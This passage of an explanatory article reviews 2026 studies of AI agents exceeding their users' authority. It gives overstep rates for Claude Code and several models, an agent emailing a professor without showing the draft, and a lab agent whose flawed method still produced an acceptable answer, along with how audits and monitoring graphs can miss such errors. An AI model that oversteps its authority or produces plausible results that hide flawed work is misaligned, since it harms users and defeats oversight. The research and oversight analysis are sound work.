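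Many instructions can't be turned into such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language with its built-in controls. An automated classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested the true share was lower. For example, a permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect the content. A rule against promising clients something the company can't deliver would have the same problem.

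Clear instructions are still worth writing. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. Claude Code never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without it. People rarely write such a statement for an errand.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured overstepping in many kinds of work. It begins with an imagined case much like Yue's. The agent deletes nothing important, but the study still counts this as a failure because the user had asked only for suggestions.

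The researchers collected 44 real cases of overstepping and developed them into 286 tasks in areas including travel, shopping and office work. The agent could complete each task within its authority, but nothing prevented it from overstepping. The researchers ran every task on four models, each with two levels of reasoning and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, reasoning level and software.

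In everyday use, agents probably go beyond what a user allowed in fewer than one errand in five, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But the researchers counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance, and their tasks were short. The models were also older than the best ones now available.

Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its limits. More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped. Ordinary pressures, such as those in a user's instructions or an agent's surroundings, led to more overstepping (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

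Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. But the user was a simulation that refused every proposal outside the agent's authority. Real people were less strict in Yan's experiment with email and travel errands, where they approved 40% of the excessive actions. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a user who chooses it to be interrupted less may miss some useful questions.

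### Regret after a successful result

An agent can do what the user asked and still go further than she wanted. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One task was to have it draft and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing them the draft first.

Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. On a 1-to-5 scale, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when people regret letting an agent do something even though it did it well.

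The students had been told to have the email sent, so it's debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. One acknowledged asking it to send the email but still thought a person should review it first, in case they wanted to add something or leave something out. This student evidently meant "send once I've seen it", which no permission check could reliably detect from the instruction alone.

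Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people mind an agent's action most when it is irreversible and other people can see it, even if the stakes are only moderate. The students were much less concerned when the agent identified which version of an assignment to hand in, although a mistake could have lowered their grade. But the agent didn't hand anything in, so they could still check its choice. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of irreversibility and of other people seeing the result. It also doesn't show that the students would still read each preview after a month, but it does suggest that personal agents should start by saving outgoing mail as drafts.

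### What a biology laboratory found when it checked agents

A supervisor who reviews only some results has to decide which ones to check and how closely. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. It distinguishes between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing the work afterwards.

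In the auditing case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. Checking only the answer would have missed the error, which the team found by reviewing the agent's method.

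The lead researcher used a graph of two of a fly's legs for monitoring. The left and right legs should alternate as the fly walks, so if they don't, the researcher can see at once that something is wrong. But the graph can still look right when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

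Steering the agent was difficult because the team couldn't settle how much of the method to put in the instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while long ones took more work and could give away the solution the team wanted to test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with long instructions but cost more to run.

These few examples come from one laboratory, where the researchers were testing agents, not trying to do other work at the same time. Passi and Singh also note that the team didn't watch the agents continuously, so the graph shows how a quick check can fail, not how well people monitor a live agent. But all three problems could arise with the trip to Leeds. The hotel confirmation is a plausible result, a glance at it wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the instructions contained the wrong day.

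The user should therefore review every booking and outgoing message against its source, such as the client's latest email. For archived mail, a random sample is enough. Suppose the agent archives 200 emails in an afternoon and four of them were important. If she checks 20 at random, she has about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. Over five such afternoons, the chance rises to 88%. She won't find every misfiled email this way, but she will probably learn within a week that the agent has a problem.

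### What software can't know, and who is answerable

Software is clearly better than a person at applying the same limit to the five-hundredth action as to the first, but it can use only what someone has told it or what it can infer. The user never told the agent that the meeting had moved, because she had forgotten the email herself. No permission, cap or Claude Code-style check would have flagged Monday as the wrong night. Free cancellation would have protected her, provided she compared the booking with her email before six.

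If she didn't, the hotel would charge her card and the client would blame her. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They argue that the companies that build agents and the organisations that adopt them should share the work of oversight. This requires records people can follow and staff with enough time and authority to act on what they find. An employer could provide much of this for a business trip, but someone using an agent at home has to rely on the company that built it.

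Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, guarding against overreliance and stopping them. The Act's high-risk categories include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. Sorting mail and booking trains are not among them, so Article 14 does not generally apply to a private user's own errand agent.

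The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users. The user with the report is travelling for work, so she couldn't rely on that exemption, but this makes no difference while her agent only runs errands. If she had it rank job applicants for her company, the rules for high-risk systems could apply. These require an employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
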